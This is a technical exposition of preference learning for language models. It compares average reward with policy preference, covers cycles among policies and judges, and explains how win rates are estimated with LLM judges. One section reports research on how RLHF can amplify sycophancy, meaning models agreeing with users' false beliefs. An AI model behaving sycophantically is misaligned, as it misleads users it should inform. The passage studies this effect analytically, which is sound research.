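The two measures disagree because average reward gives more weight to a decisive win than average preference does. A produces y₁ two thirds of the time and loses to B by a moderate margin. It produces y₂ the other third of the time and beats B decisively. A's average reward margin over B is (1/3 × 1.504) − (2/3 × 0.693) = 0.039, so A comes out ahead. The average of the response preferences minus one half is (1/3 × 0.318) − (2/3 × 0.167) = −0.005, so A falls behind by this measure.

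The margins in this example are tiny, but other rewards give larger ones. If the rewards are 0, log 10,000 and log 10, A's average reward is 3.07 and B's is 2.30, yet B wins 61% of the time.

The two objectives can disagree even when each prompt has only two responses, because they weight prompts differently. Suppose prompt 1 in the earlier two-prompt example makes up 88% of the draws instead of 70%. Then π scores 0.502 against π' and is preferred. But its average reward under the Bradley-Terry model is about 0.01 lower than that of π', because the preference on prompt 2 is more lopsided, and log-odds give lopsided preferences more weight than probabilities do.

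### When the two objectives agree

Average reward and policy preference have the same best policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the developer can choose any policy, and there is no penalty. For each prompt, this policy always gives the response with the highest reward, which maximizes average reward. It also scores at least one half against any opponent, because under the Bradley-Terry model the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time. In the example of Munos and colleagues, y₂ is best under both objectives once the restriction is removed.

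The two objectives agree only on which policy is best. Without the restriction, policies A and B are still available, and the objectives still rank them in opposite orders.

A KL penalty can bring the disagreement back. Munos and colleagues describe a policy that first chooses how often to give y₃, and then how to divide the remaining probability between y₁ and y₂. If a strong penalty keeps that division close to two to one, the policy is almost restricted to mixtures of A and B.

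An ordinary penalty on the whole policy can also make the two objectives favor different policies. Without a penalty, the best response depends only on the order of the payoffs, but with one, the sizes of the differences matter too. Take the rewards 0, log 10,000 and log 10 again, with a reference policy and an opponent that both give each response a third of the time. Then y₃ is a quarter of the way from y₁ to y₂ in reward, but 43% of the way in preference over the opponent. If we choose τ for each objective so that y₂ is ten times as likely as y₁, the policy trained on average reward gives y₃ 14% of the time, and the one trained on policy preference gives it 20% of the time. No pair of values for τ makes the two policies equal, unless the penalties are so strong that neither policy moves from the reference.

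### Rare responses that almost always lose

A response that almost everyone rejects has log-odds far below zero, so it can lower a policy's average reward a lot even if it is rare. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this effect by dividing the responses to a prompt into sycophantic ones, which agree with a user's false belief, and ones that correct it. They prove that the sycophantic responses can win almost every comparison with the correcting ones and still have a lower average reward, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

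For example, suppose every correcting response has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correcting one 60% of the time, so each has a reward of log 1.5, or 0.41. The remaining one in ten loses at odds of 50 to 1, so it has a reward of −log 50, or −3.91. The agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.91 = −0.03.

The reversal requires much more extreme odds when the lead is larger. For a policy to win 90% of comparisons and still have a negative average reward in a construction of this kind, its rare agreeing responses would have to lose at about 10¹⁹ to 1. Nobody could collect enough human judgments to establish such odds. The practical risk is therefore greatest when typical preferences are mild.

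The difference affects training. Shapira and colleagues prove that RLHF with a very strong KL penalty moves probability toward the group of responses with the higher average reward, so agreeing responses become slightly less likely in the 54% example. Maximizing policy preference against the starting model, also with a very strong penalty, moves probability toward the group that wins more than half of its comparisons with the other group, so agreeing responses become slightly more likely.

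With a weaker penalty, RLHF also favors agreement in this example. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/τ) and rescales them to sum to one. This makes responses with high rewards much more common, but it can't push the probability of rejected responses below zero. If half of the starting model's responses agree with the user, that share rises to 57% at τ = 1. So the large negative rewards deter the policy from agreeing only when the penalty keeps it very close to the starting model.

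Shapira and colleagues also measured the difference in average reward on real questions. They sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When a model sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

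### A fitted reward depends on which responses were compared

So far the rewards have been exact, but a developer has to estimate them from comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the estimated rewards depend on which responses the dataset contains. Munos and colleagues prove that if a single policy writes both responses in each pair and the data is unlimited, the estimated rewards reproduce each response's average preference over that policy. The estimated preference between two particular responses can still be wrong.

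Rock-paper-scissors makes this easy to see, since no set of rewards can match its cycle. The fitted rewards depend on how often the policy that wrote the data plays each move:

| Policy that wrote the data | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Half paper, a quarter each of the others | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

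In the second row, paper wins 62.5% of the time against the policy that wrote the data, and the fitted rewards reproduce this figure. But they also imply that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, when it always loses. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards depend on the policy that wrote the data whenever the Bradley-Terry model fails to match the preferences exactly. Some other policy that gives the same set of responses with different probabilities would lead to different fitted rewards.

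Their result also connects the fitted reward to policy preference, because the fitted reward ranks responses by their average preference over the policy that wrote the data. This ranking is a Borda count. Without a penalty, a policy that maximizes the fitted reward is therefore the best response to the policy that wrote the data. In the second row, the maximizing policy always plays paper, so it would lose every round to scissors.

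Developers don't always draw both responses from one policy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) allows any method of choosing pairs. It shows that fitting the rewards minimizes the KL divergence between the true response preference and the preference implied by the rewards, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. A pair that never appears has no influence on the fit. For example, if rock-paper-scissors data include no comparisons of paper with scissors, the remaining comparisons perfectly fit a ranking of paper first, rock second and scissors third. The fitted rewards then rank paper above scissors, even though scissors always beats paper. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, fitting recovers the correct preference for every pair in the data, regardless of how often each one appears.

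The Bradley-Terry model can also fit well because of how developers built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which one process generates the winning response and another independently generates the losing one. For instance, a developer might label every answer from a strong model as better than every answer from a weak one. Such data always satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, even if people's actual preferences form a cycle. The reward of a response is the log of its probability under the winning process divided by its probability under the losing one, so an answer that the strong model gives 30% of the time and the weak model 10% of the time has a reward of log 3.

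### What a preference model changes

Instead of a reward model, a developer can train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y' | x) directly. Munos and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best estimate for each pair is the share of people who prefer y to y'. This share doesn't depend on how often the pair occurs in the data, as long as it occurs. In rock-paper-scissors, an ideal preference model would learn all three preferences from any of the datasets in the table.

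They expect this to help when developers alternate between collecting data and training. As the policy changes, the responses that people compare change too, and an earlier reward model may no longer be the best fit. A preference model could keep what it has learned and add the new comparisons.

Munos and colleagues add, however, that with finite data or a model that can't represent every preference, the estimates do depend on where the data came from, because they are more accurate where there are more comparisons. A model trained on a thousand comparisons of rock with paper and two of paper with scissors may well get the second pair wrong.

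Halpern and colleagues warn that policy optimization can magnify small errors in a fitted reward. If the difference between two rewards is off by 0.1, the relative odds of the two responses are off by a factor of e^(0.1/τ), which is 1.1 at τ = 1 but 7.4 at τ = 0.05. The same formula applies to a preference model when the opponent is fixed, with the preference over that opponent in place of the reward. Unlike a reward, a preference model can represent a cycle accurately, but it still needs enough comparisons of the responses that the trained policy will give.

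## How comparing policies differs from comparing single responses

Policy preference is an average over prompts and responses, so it can disagree with a comparison of single responses. In the examples below, the judge always prefers the better response unless the text gives other probabilities, so any disagreement comes from the averaging.

### The most likely response can win while the policy loses

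Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, one excellent, one middling and two bad. Policy π gives the excellent answer with probability 0.4 and each bad answer with probability 0.3. Policy π' always gives the middling answer. The most likely answer from π is the excellent one, which beats the middling one. But π gives the excellent answer only 40% of the time and loses otherwise, so P(π ≻ π') = 0.4.

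A policy can also win more often than it loses even if its most likely answer is a losing one. For example, if π gives a bad answer with probability 0.4 and each of two excellent answers with probability 0.3, it wins 60% of the time.

The difference matters to anyone who tests a model at one sampling setting and uses it at another. Most software has a temperature setting, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each of the four answers is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities before rescaling, and π gives the excellent answer 47% of the time instead of 40%. Below a temperature of about 0.41, π gives it more than half the time and is preferred. Near zero, π wins almost every comparison. Two developers who compare the same two networks at different temperatures could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

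The most likely response is an even poorer guide to a policy when responses are long. If that response has 100 tokens and each has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, the model writes that exact response about once in 38,000 draws, so users will almost never see it.

### The size of a loss doesn't count

Suppose π gives an excellent answer 51% of the time and a harmful one 49% of the time, while π' always gives an adequate answer. Then π is preferred, by 0.51 to 0.49. It would have the same score if its worse answer were only a little too long. Average reward can separate these cases. With rewards of 1 for the excellent answer, 0 for the adequate one and −100 for the harmful one, π has an average reward of −48.49. If the worse answer is only too long and has a reward of −0.1, the average is 0.46.

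One reply is that maximizing policy preference would not produce π. The harmful answer loses to both other answers, so moving probability from it to the excellent answer raises the score against any opponent. A policy that always gives the excellent answer scores 1 against π' and 0.745 against π.

This is a good reply when the developer can choose any policy, but often the choice is narrower. A hospital buying a model has to pick from the finished models on offer. If those are π and π', the hospital will pick π if it goes by policy preference, and the possibility of a better policy doesn't help it.

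A model may also be unable to tell which of its answers are excellent and which are harmful. Suppose it receives many questions about drug doses. A definite answer is correct for 51% of them and dangerously wrong for the rest, while advice to ask a pharmacist is always adequate. The model can only choose how often to give a definite answer. Policy preference against a policy that always gives the advice is highest when the model always gives a definite answer. An unrestricted policy would give the correct dose every time, but this model can't implement it.

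A KL penalty also restricts the choice of policy. Suppose training uses π as the reference policy and maximizes preference over π' with a KL penalty of weight τ. The best policy then multiplies π's odds of giving an excellent answer by e^(1/τ). It still gives the harmful answer 26% of the time at τ = 1, and about once in 23,000 responses at τ = 0.1.

The response preferences can reflect some of the harm if people are less certain about mild differences. If they prefer the excellent answer to the adequate one with probability 0.9, and the adequate one to the harmful one with probability 0.999, π scores 0.46 and loses. But if π gave the excellent answer 60% of the time, it would score 0.54 and win.

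### The mix of prompts can decide the ranking

In the earlier two-prompt example, π scores 0.53 on prompt 1 and 0.30 on prompt 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, π' is preferred. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1,

P(π ≻ π') = 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.507,

so π is preferred, although neither policy has changed and no one has changed their mind about any response. The overall score always lies between the lowest and the highest score on a single prompt. New weights can therefore reverse the result only if each policy wins on at least one prompt.

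The ranking of real language models can change with the type of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model's score depends on ten tags that describe the prompt, such as Code or Creativity. Among ten language models, Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and both 95% confidence intervals contained only a single rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding prompts (interval 1 to 3) and ninth on the creative ones (interval 4 to 10). Which of these two models is preferred overall therefore depends on how much coding and creative writing ρ contains.

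The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain because the fit assumes that each tag adds a fixed amount to a model's score. Grok-4 ranked fifth on prompts tagged only as Code. It came last on complex coding prompts because those also carry tags such as Problem Solving and Real World, and it ranked ninth on each of these. Other comparisons hardly depend on the weights. For example, ChatGPT-4o ranked in the top five on every tag, while Amazon Nova never ranked above seventh.

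A rare kind of prompt has almost no effect on policy preference. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of the prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena. If a model went from losing every SQL comparison to winning every one, its policy preference over any opponent on those prompts would rise by only 0.006. A company that needs a model for SQL should compare models on its own prompt distribution.

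Averaging over prompts also produces win rates that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula, even if the formula holds exactly on each prompt, as Frick and colleagues point out. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and three language models, each of which always gives the same response to a given prompt. On the first prompt, A's response has a score of log 9 and the other two have scores of 0. On the second, A and B both have log 9 and C has 0. On average, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would multiply these odds and predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but A actually wins 90% of the time. A leaderboard that gives each model one score can only approximate these three win rates.

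### A policy can lose on most prompts and still win

Suppose three prompts are equally common and π scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 on them. It loses on two of the three, but it is preferred overall because its average score, 0.567, is above 0.5. Similarly, a political party can win the most votes in a country while losing most of the districts.

A policy can win the overall comparison while winning on an arbitrarily small fraction of prompts. If it scores 0.499 on 99 prompts out of 100 and 1 on the hundredth, its average is 0.504, so it wins. This may be reasonable, since the opponent's advantage on the 99 prompts is tiny. But a user who never sends the hundredth prompt would be slightly better off with the opponent.

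Different prompts can also go to different models. Frick and colleagues trained a router that predicts how people would rank the available models on each prompt, then sends the prompt to the top-ranked model. They entered four versions of the router in Chatbot Arena in January 2025, with 34 models to choose from. The best version scored 1389, and the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1364. On Arena's scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. The router sent many math prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206.

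### Policies that beat one another in a circle

Averaging can also create a cycle among policies when single responses have a perfect order. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the higher number. Each policy chooses among three numbers with equal probability:

- π₁ gives 2, 4 or 9,
- π₂ gives 1, 6 or 8,
- π₃ gives 3, 5 or 7.

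Comparing π₁ with π₂ gives nine equally likely pairs of numbers. π₁ wins in five of them, because 9 beats all three of π₂'s numbers, while 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. π₂ beats π₃ in five pairs, because 8 beats all three of π₃'s numbers and 6 beats 3 and 5. π₃ beats π₁ in five pairs, because 7 and 5 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2. Each policy therefore beats the next in the cycle with probability 5/9, or about 0.556.

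As in rock-paper-scissors, no scores for the three policies can reproduce this cycle. If the numbers were rewards, all three policies would tie with an average reward of 5.

Cycles of this kind can be more lopsided. Suppose one policy always gives 3. A second gives 4 with probability 0.618 and 1 otherwise, so it beats the first 61.8% of the time. A third gives 2 with probability 0.618 and 5 otherwise, so it loses to the first 61.8% of the time. But the third beats the second whenever it gives 5, and also when it gives 2 and the second gives 1, so it wins with probability 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.618. If responses are perfectly ordered, no cycle of three policies can have all three win rates above 0.618.

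### The circle survives under the Bradley-Terry model

The judge in the dice example is always certain, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow, but the cycle doesn't require certainty. If each response's score is 5 times its number, two different numbers differ in score by at least 5, so the judge prefers the higher one with probability at least σ(5) = 0.993. In each match, one policy has the higher number in five of the nine pairs, so its win rate is at least 5/9 × 0.993, or about 0.55. The policies therefore still form a cycle, even though preferences between single responses follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

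With a less decisive judge, this cycle weakens and then disappears. The table shows what happens when the score is a smaller multiple of the number:

| Score of response n | Preference for n + 1 over n | π₁ over π₂ | π₂ over π₃ | π₃ over π₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5n | 0.993 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| n | 0.731 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| n/2 | 0.622 | 0.491 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

In the last row, π₂ beats both of the others. When two scores are close together, the logistic function is almost a straight line, so policy preference is almost the same as comparing average rewards, and such comparisons can't form a cycle. Cycles from sampling are therefore more of a concern when the judge strongly prefers some responses to others.

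### Cycles that come from prompts

Policies can also form a cycle if each always gives the same response to a given prompt. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and everyone agrees on the following rankings of the responses from policies A, B and C:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | A | B | C |
| **Prompt 2** | B | C | A |
| **Prompt 3** | C | A | B |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. The first policy in each of these pairs wins two thirds of the time. Prompt 1 might ask for code, where A is strongest, prompt 2 for medical advice, where B is strongest, and prompt 3 for a poem, where C is strongest.

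The cycle depends on the prompt weights. A loses to B only on prompt 2, so A beats B overall as long as prompt 2 has a weight below one half. The other two matches each depend on a different prompt in the same way, so the cycle exists only if every prompt has a weight below one half. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A beats B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.6, so A is the clear winner. Changing the prompt distribution can therefore create or remove a cycle, as well as reverse a single comparison.

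### Cycles that come from people

A cycle can also arise on a single prompt with fixed responses, if people disagree. Munos and colleagues imagine three raters, each of whom gives every response a score and prefers the one with the higher score:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Rater 2** | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **Rater 3** | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each rater is consistent, but raters 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, raters 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and raters 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly drawn rater holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3.

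The columns contain the same numbers as the three dice policies, where the win rates were only 5/9. The win rates differ because two dice policies draw their numbers independently, so all nine pairs can occur. Here one rater scores both responses, so the 2 for y₁ is compared only with the 1 for y₂.

It is less clear how often real disagreement produces a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. In a simulation that drew these divisions at random, about 6% produced a cycle. But real populations aren't divided at random, and studies of large real elections usually find cycles in only about 1% of cases.

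A language model can give far more responses than an election has candidates, which leaves more room for cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three raters each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They prove the same for the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher, if no response is more than a fixed number of times stronger than another. The chance that one response beats all the others shrinks toward zero, roughly like 1/√n with three raters and almost like 1/n with many.

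But these results concern a panel with a fixed number of raters. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random person ranks one response above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the response preferences of the whole population contain no cycle. The cycles appear because the majority of a small panel sometimes differs from the majority of the population. The theorem is a good reason to expect cycles in data from a few raters per prompt, but it doesn't show that large populations have them. It also applies poorly to a factual question where one answer is correct and most of the others are far worse.

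### Cycles that come from an inconsistent judge

So far every individual judge has had a consistent ranking. A single judge can fail to have one, for example by preferring whichever response is better on two criteria out of three. Suppose A, B and C rank like this:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| **B** | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| **C** | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

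This judge is deterministic. It prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, each with probability 1.

Language models that act as judges can be inconsistent too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items in four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

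Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain such choices. If a judge compares scores with independent noise added, and prefers A to B and B to C, then its preference for A over C must be at least as strong as each of the other two. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every task. They still broke it when the wording of the question and the order of the two items stayed the same. A judge can break the rule without having cyclic preferences. For example, a judge that prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.6 breaks it but still ranks A first, B second and C third.

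Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may behave as if it picked one of several consistent rankings at random each time it made a choice. This would produce cycles, as happens in a group of people who disagree. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, with the effective number of rankings ranging from one to almost five. The explanation can't cover every case, since some of the language models that broke the rule needed only one ranking.

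A cycle in a judge's preferences may not be evidence of what people want. The judges were also inconsistent when comparing city populations, which have a true order. A developer who uses such a judge in place of people could find a cycle among policies that people would rank without one.

When three policies form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, we can sometimes tell from the win rates that individual judges are inconsistent. If a judge compares one response from each policy to the same prompt and ranks them consistently, at most two of those three wins can occur. If every judge is consistent, the three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, and the smallest can't exceed 2/3. This limit holds however much the policies, prompts and judges vary, and it also holds for judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. If all three true win rates are above 2/3, at least some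 of the judges must be inconsistent.

### Which cycles remain when any policy is allowed

Suppose that on every prompt, some response beats or ties each of the others. A policy that always gives such a response scores at least one half against any opponent on every prompt, and therefore at least one half overall. A developer who can choose any policy can therefore choose one that no other policy beats, even when sampling or the mix of prompts creates cycles among other policies.

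In the dice example, that policy always answers 9. It scores 0.833 against π₁ and 1 against π₂ and π₃. In the three-prompt example, it takes A's response on prompt 1, B's on prompt 2 and C's on prompt 3. It ties with each of the original policies on one prompt and wins on the other two, which gives 0.833. The router of Frick and colleagues is a practical version of this second policy, but it can choose only among its 34 models' responses and has to predict which one people will like.

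The original policies still beat one another in a cycle, but this no longer matters to a developer who can use the better policy. The same can be true of a cycle in people's preferences between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, but prefer y₄ to all three, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A policy that always gives y₄ therefore beats every other policy.

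With the three raters of Munos and colleagues, whichever response a policy always gives, another response beats it two thirds of the time. Changing the prompt distribution doesn't help, because the preferences form a cycle on a single prompt. Making the policy less random doesn't help either. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties between responses, a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt is unbeaten on that prompt only if the response beats every other one. When no response does, an unbeaten policy has to choose randomly among several responses, as a later section explains. An inconsistent judge can also leave the developer with no response that beats every other one.

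Cycles from sampling and prompts still matter when the choice of policies is limited. If someone can only pick one of the three dice policies, another will beat whichever one they pick. Dudík and colleagues studied this problem with 136 methods of ranking search results, using simulated users' clicks to decide which ranking was better. When they drew groups of these methods at random, the chance that one method beat all the others in its group fell rapidly as the groups grew.

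Sampling more than once can help, even with only a few responses to choose from. If π₁ draws two numbers and submits the higher one, it submits 9 five times out of nine, and its score against π₃ rises from 0.444 to 0.667. It also beats π₂, by 0.704 to 0.296. Selecting the better response requires a way to tell which one it is.

Whether a cycle comes from prompts or from people also depends on what the prompt contains. Suppose each of the three raters states their tastes in the prompt. There are then three different prompts, each with a clear order of preference among the responses. A policy can give y₃ to rater 1, y₂ to rater 2 and y₁ to rater 3, scoring 0.833 against any policy that gives everyone the same response. If the raters all send the same words, the policy can't match responses to raters, and the cycle remains.

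## Measuring which of two models is preferred

A developer estimates policy preference from a sample, usually in four steps:

1. Draw n prompts from the prompt distribution.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from each model, independently.
3. Show each pair of responses to the judge in both orders. A model scores 1 if the judge picks its response both times, 0 if the judge picks the other response both times, and 0.5 otherwise.
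4. Average the scores over the prompts to get the win rate.

The judge is often another language model, mainly because people are slow and expensive. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for roughly 60,000 judgments.

### Sampling error

If the true policy preference is p and every prompt produces a win or a loss, the standard error of the win rate over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 800 prompts and p near one half, this is √(0.25/800) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured win rate of 53% is compatible with a true value just below 50%. Ties reduce the standard error slightly, to 1.6 points if 15% of the prompts end in a tie.

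Confirming a small lead takes many prompts, because halving the error requires four times as many. The developer needs about 2,400 prompts for the interval around a measured win rate of 52% to exclude 50%, and about 960,000 if the measured win rate is 50.1%. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that model evaluations in general should be analyzed with statistics of this kind.

### Variation between prompts and between responses

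Scores vary between prompts and also, on any given prompt, with the responses and judgments sampled. If every score is 0 or 1, the two parts of the variance add up:

variance of one score = variance of P(π ≻ π' | x) between prompts + average of P(π ≻ π' | x) × (1 − P(π ≻ π' | x)).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly divides the noise in evaluations in general into "data noise" from the choice of questions and "prediction noise" from the sampling of answers.

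In the earlier two-prompt example, with scores of 0.53 and 0.30 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the variance between prompts is 0.011 and the variance within them is 0.237, so about 96% of the variance comes from sampling and judging. Drawing k independent pairs of responses for each prompt divides the within-prompt variance by k. With 800 draws from ρ, going from one pair to ten cuts the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.7. If each model always gave the same response to a given prompt and the judge always gave the same verdict on a given pair, extra pairs would add nothing, and only more prompts would help.

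One response from each model per prompt is enough to estimate the overall policy preference, and the ordinary standard error already covers variation both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. To find out how much each contributes, the developer needs several responses to the same prompt. Suppose model A wins on 400 of 800 prompts, with one response from each model per prompt. It may be evenly matched with B on every prompt, or it may always win on half of them and always lose on the rest. In the second case, a company could gain a lot by sending each prompt to the better model.

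Repeating the test on the same prompts changes the win rate by a point or two in the first case and not at all in the second. In both cases, though, a fresh set of 800 prompts could easily give 52%. A stable result on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is precise for the whole prompt distribution.

The standard error applies only to the particular models tested. It does not account for variation between training runs, which matters when comparing training methods because a second run of the same method might produce a better or worse model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that all their results come from single runs.

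### A table of measured preferences

The table that Munos and colleagues report for their fourteen summarization models is a matrix of estimated policy preferences. Each entry is the win rate of the model in the column over the model in the row. Here is a part of it:

| | RLHF | SP | MD4 | MD1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against the starting model** | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| **Against RLHF** | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.598 |
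| **Against SP** | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.592 |
| **Against MD4** | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| **Against MD1** | 0.402 | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.500 |

SP learned by self-play, against its own responses. MD1 and MD4 are versions of Nash-MD, the training method that Munos and colleagues propose.

MD1 beats all thirteen other models. Its narrowest win is 0.530, over another version, MD3. Each entry is estimated from 2,000 samples, which gives a 95% interval of at most ±0.023, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain even this win.

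The table also contains a cycle. RLHF beats SP with a win rate of 0.511, SP beats MD4 with 0.501, and MD4 beats RLHF with 0.501. A lead of 0.011 is about one standard error here, and a lead of 0.001 is about a tenth of a standard error. In another cycle, RLHF beats SP with 0.511, SP beats EMA2*, a model with averaged parameters, with 0.512, and EMA2* beats RLHF with 0.510. These leads are also only about one standard error. If three models are exactly tied and a separate sample decides each match, the measured win rates form a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A table with several closely matched models will therefore usually contain a few cycles by chance. Munos and colleagues also don't describe swapping the order of the two summaries, so a slight position bias could account for leads of this size.

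This cycle disappears in a second table from Munos and colleagues, where the judge is the smaller preference model from training instead of PaLM 2 Large. MD1 again beats every other model, but SP now beats RLHF with 0.741 instead of losing to it. SP also beats MD4, and MD4 beats RLHF. The second table includes a KL penalty, which may explain part of the change.

### Rankings against a fixed opponent

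If Munos and colleagues had compared every model only with the starting model, they would have ranked RLHF first and MD1 joint sixth. The starting model is so weak that almost every trained model beats it at least 94% of the time, so these win rates do little to distinguish the trained models. The model trained specifically to beat the starting model wins 94.3% of comparisons against it but only 14.8% against RLHF.

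Many benchmarks nevertheless compare every model with the same opponent, because ranking 20 models then takes 19 matches instead of 190. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts, ranks models by their win rate over GPT-4-Turbo. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They took 20 models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair of models, and then made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

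This happened even though there were no cycles among the 20 models. For example, suppose A beats B 52% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A then ranks above B when the opponent is A or B, but below B when the opponent is C. Xu and colleagues found a milder case: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each scored 0.50 against the other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored 0.68. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to sampling error, since a small change in win rate can swap two closely matched models.

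As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round robin, in which every model meets every other one. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results, so that each model's score reflects 19 opponents instead of one. They check the ranking against human votes from Chatbot Arena. With a correction for response length, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.950 for AlpacaEval's fixed opponent to 0.964 for the round robin. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order, rose from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 models, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17, a modest gain for ten times as many matches. Xu and colleagues get almost the same accuracy from a smaller tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength, so that adding a twentieth model takes five matches instead of 19.

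The scores from a round robin still depend on which models take part. If the developer adds ten near-copies of one model, results against that model count for more in the fit. Giving each model a single score also hides any cycles. It is better to check the matrix of win rates directly, as with MD1, to see whether some model beats all the others.

### Cycles on single prompts

A judge's verdicts on one prompt can form a cycle even when the average win rates don't. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in four groups of three models, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 to 8.5% of the prompts, depending on the group, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9 to 22.9%.

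Most of these inconsistencies come from ties rather than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a prompt as inconsistent if, for example, A tied B and B tied C but A beat C. That pattern is natural when two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, only the cycles remain, and the rates fall to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

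Many of the cycles involve a judge that can't tell which response is better. In the group of three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles, and in 22 of them at least one of its three preferences reversed when the responses were shown in the opposite order. Asking it to reason before answering made its preferences less sensitive to order but raised the number of cycles to 47.

Averaging removes most of this. Xu and colleagues called the judge twice in each order and found no cycle among whole models. When they used a single call in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

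Both of these judges are now several generations old. Results for newer ones range from no cycles at all to about 15%:

| Study | Judges | Texts | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pair Difficulty Matters* | GPT-5.4 mini and nano, Ministral 3, Gemma 3 | School texts and student essays | None |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | Several language models | Summaries | At most 1.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Long answers to questions | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |

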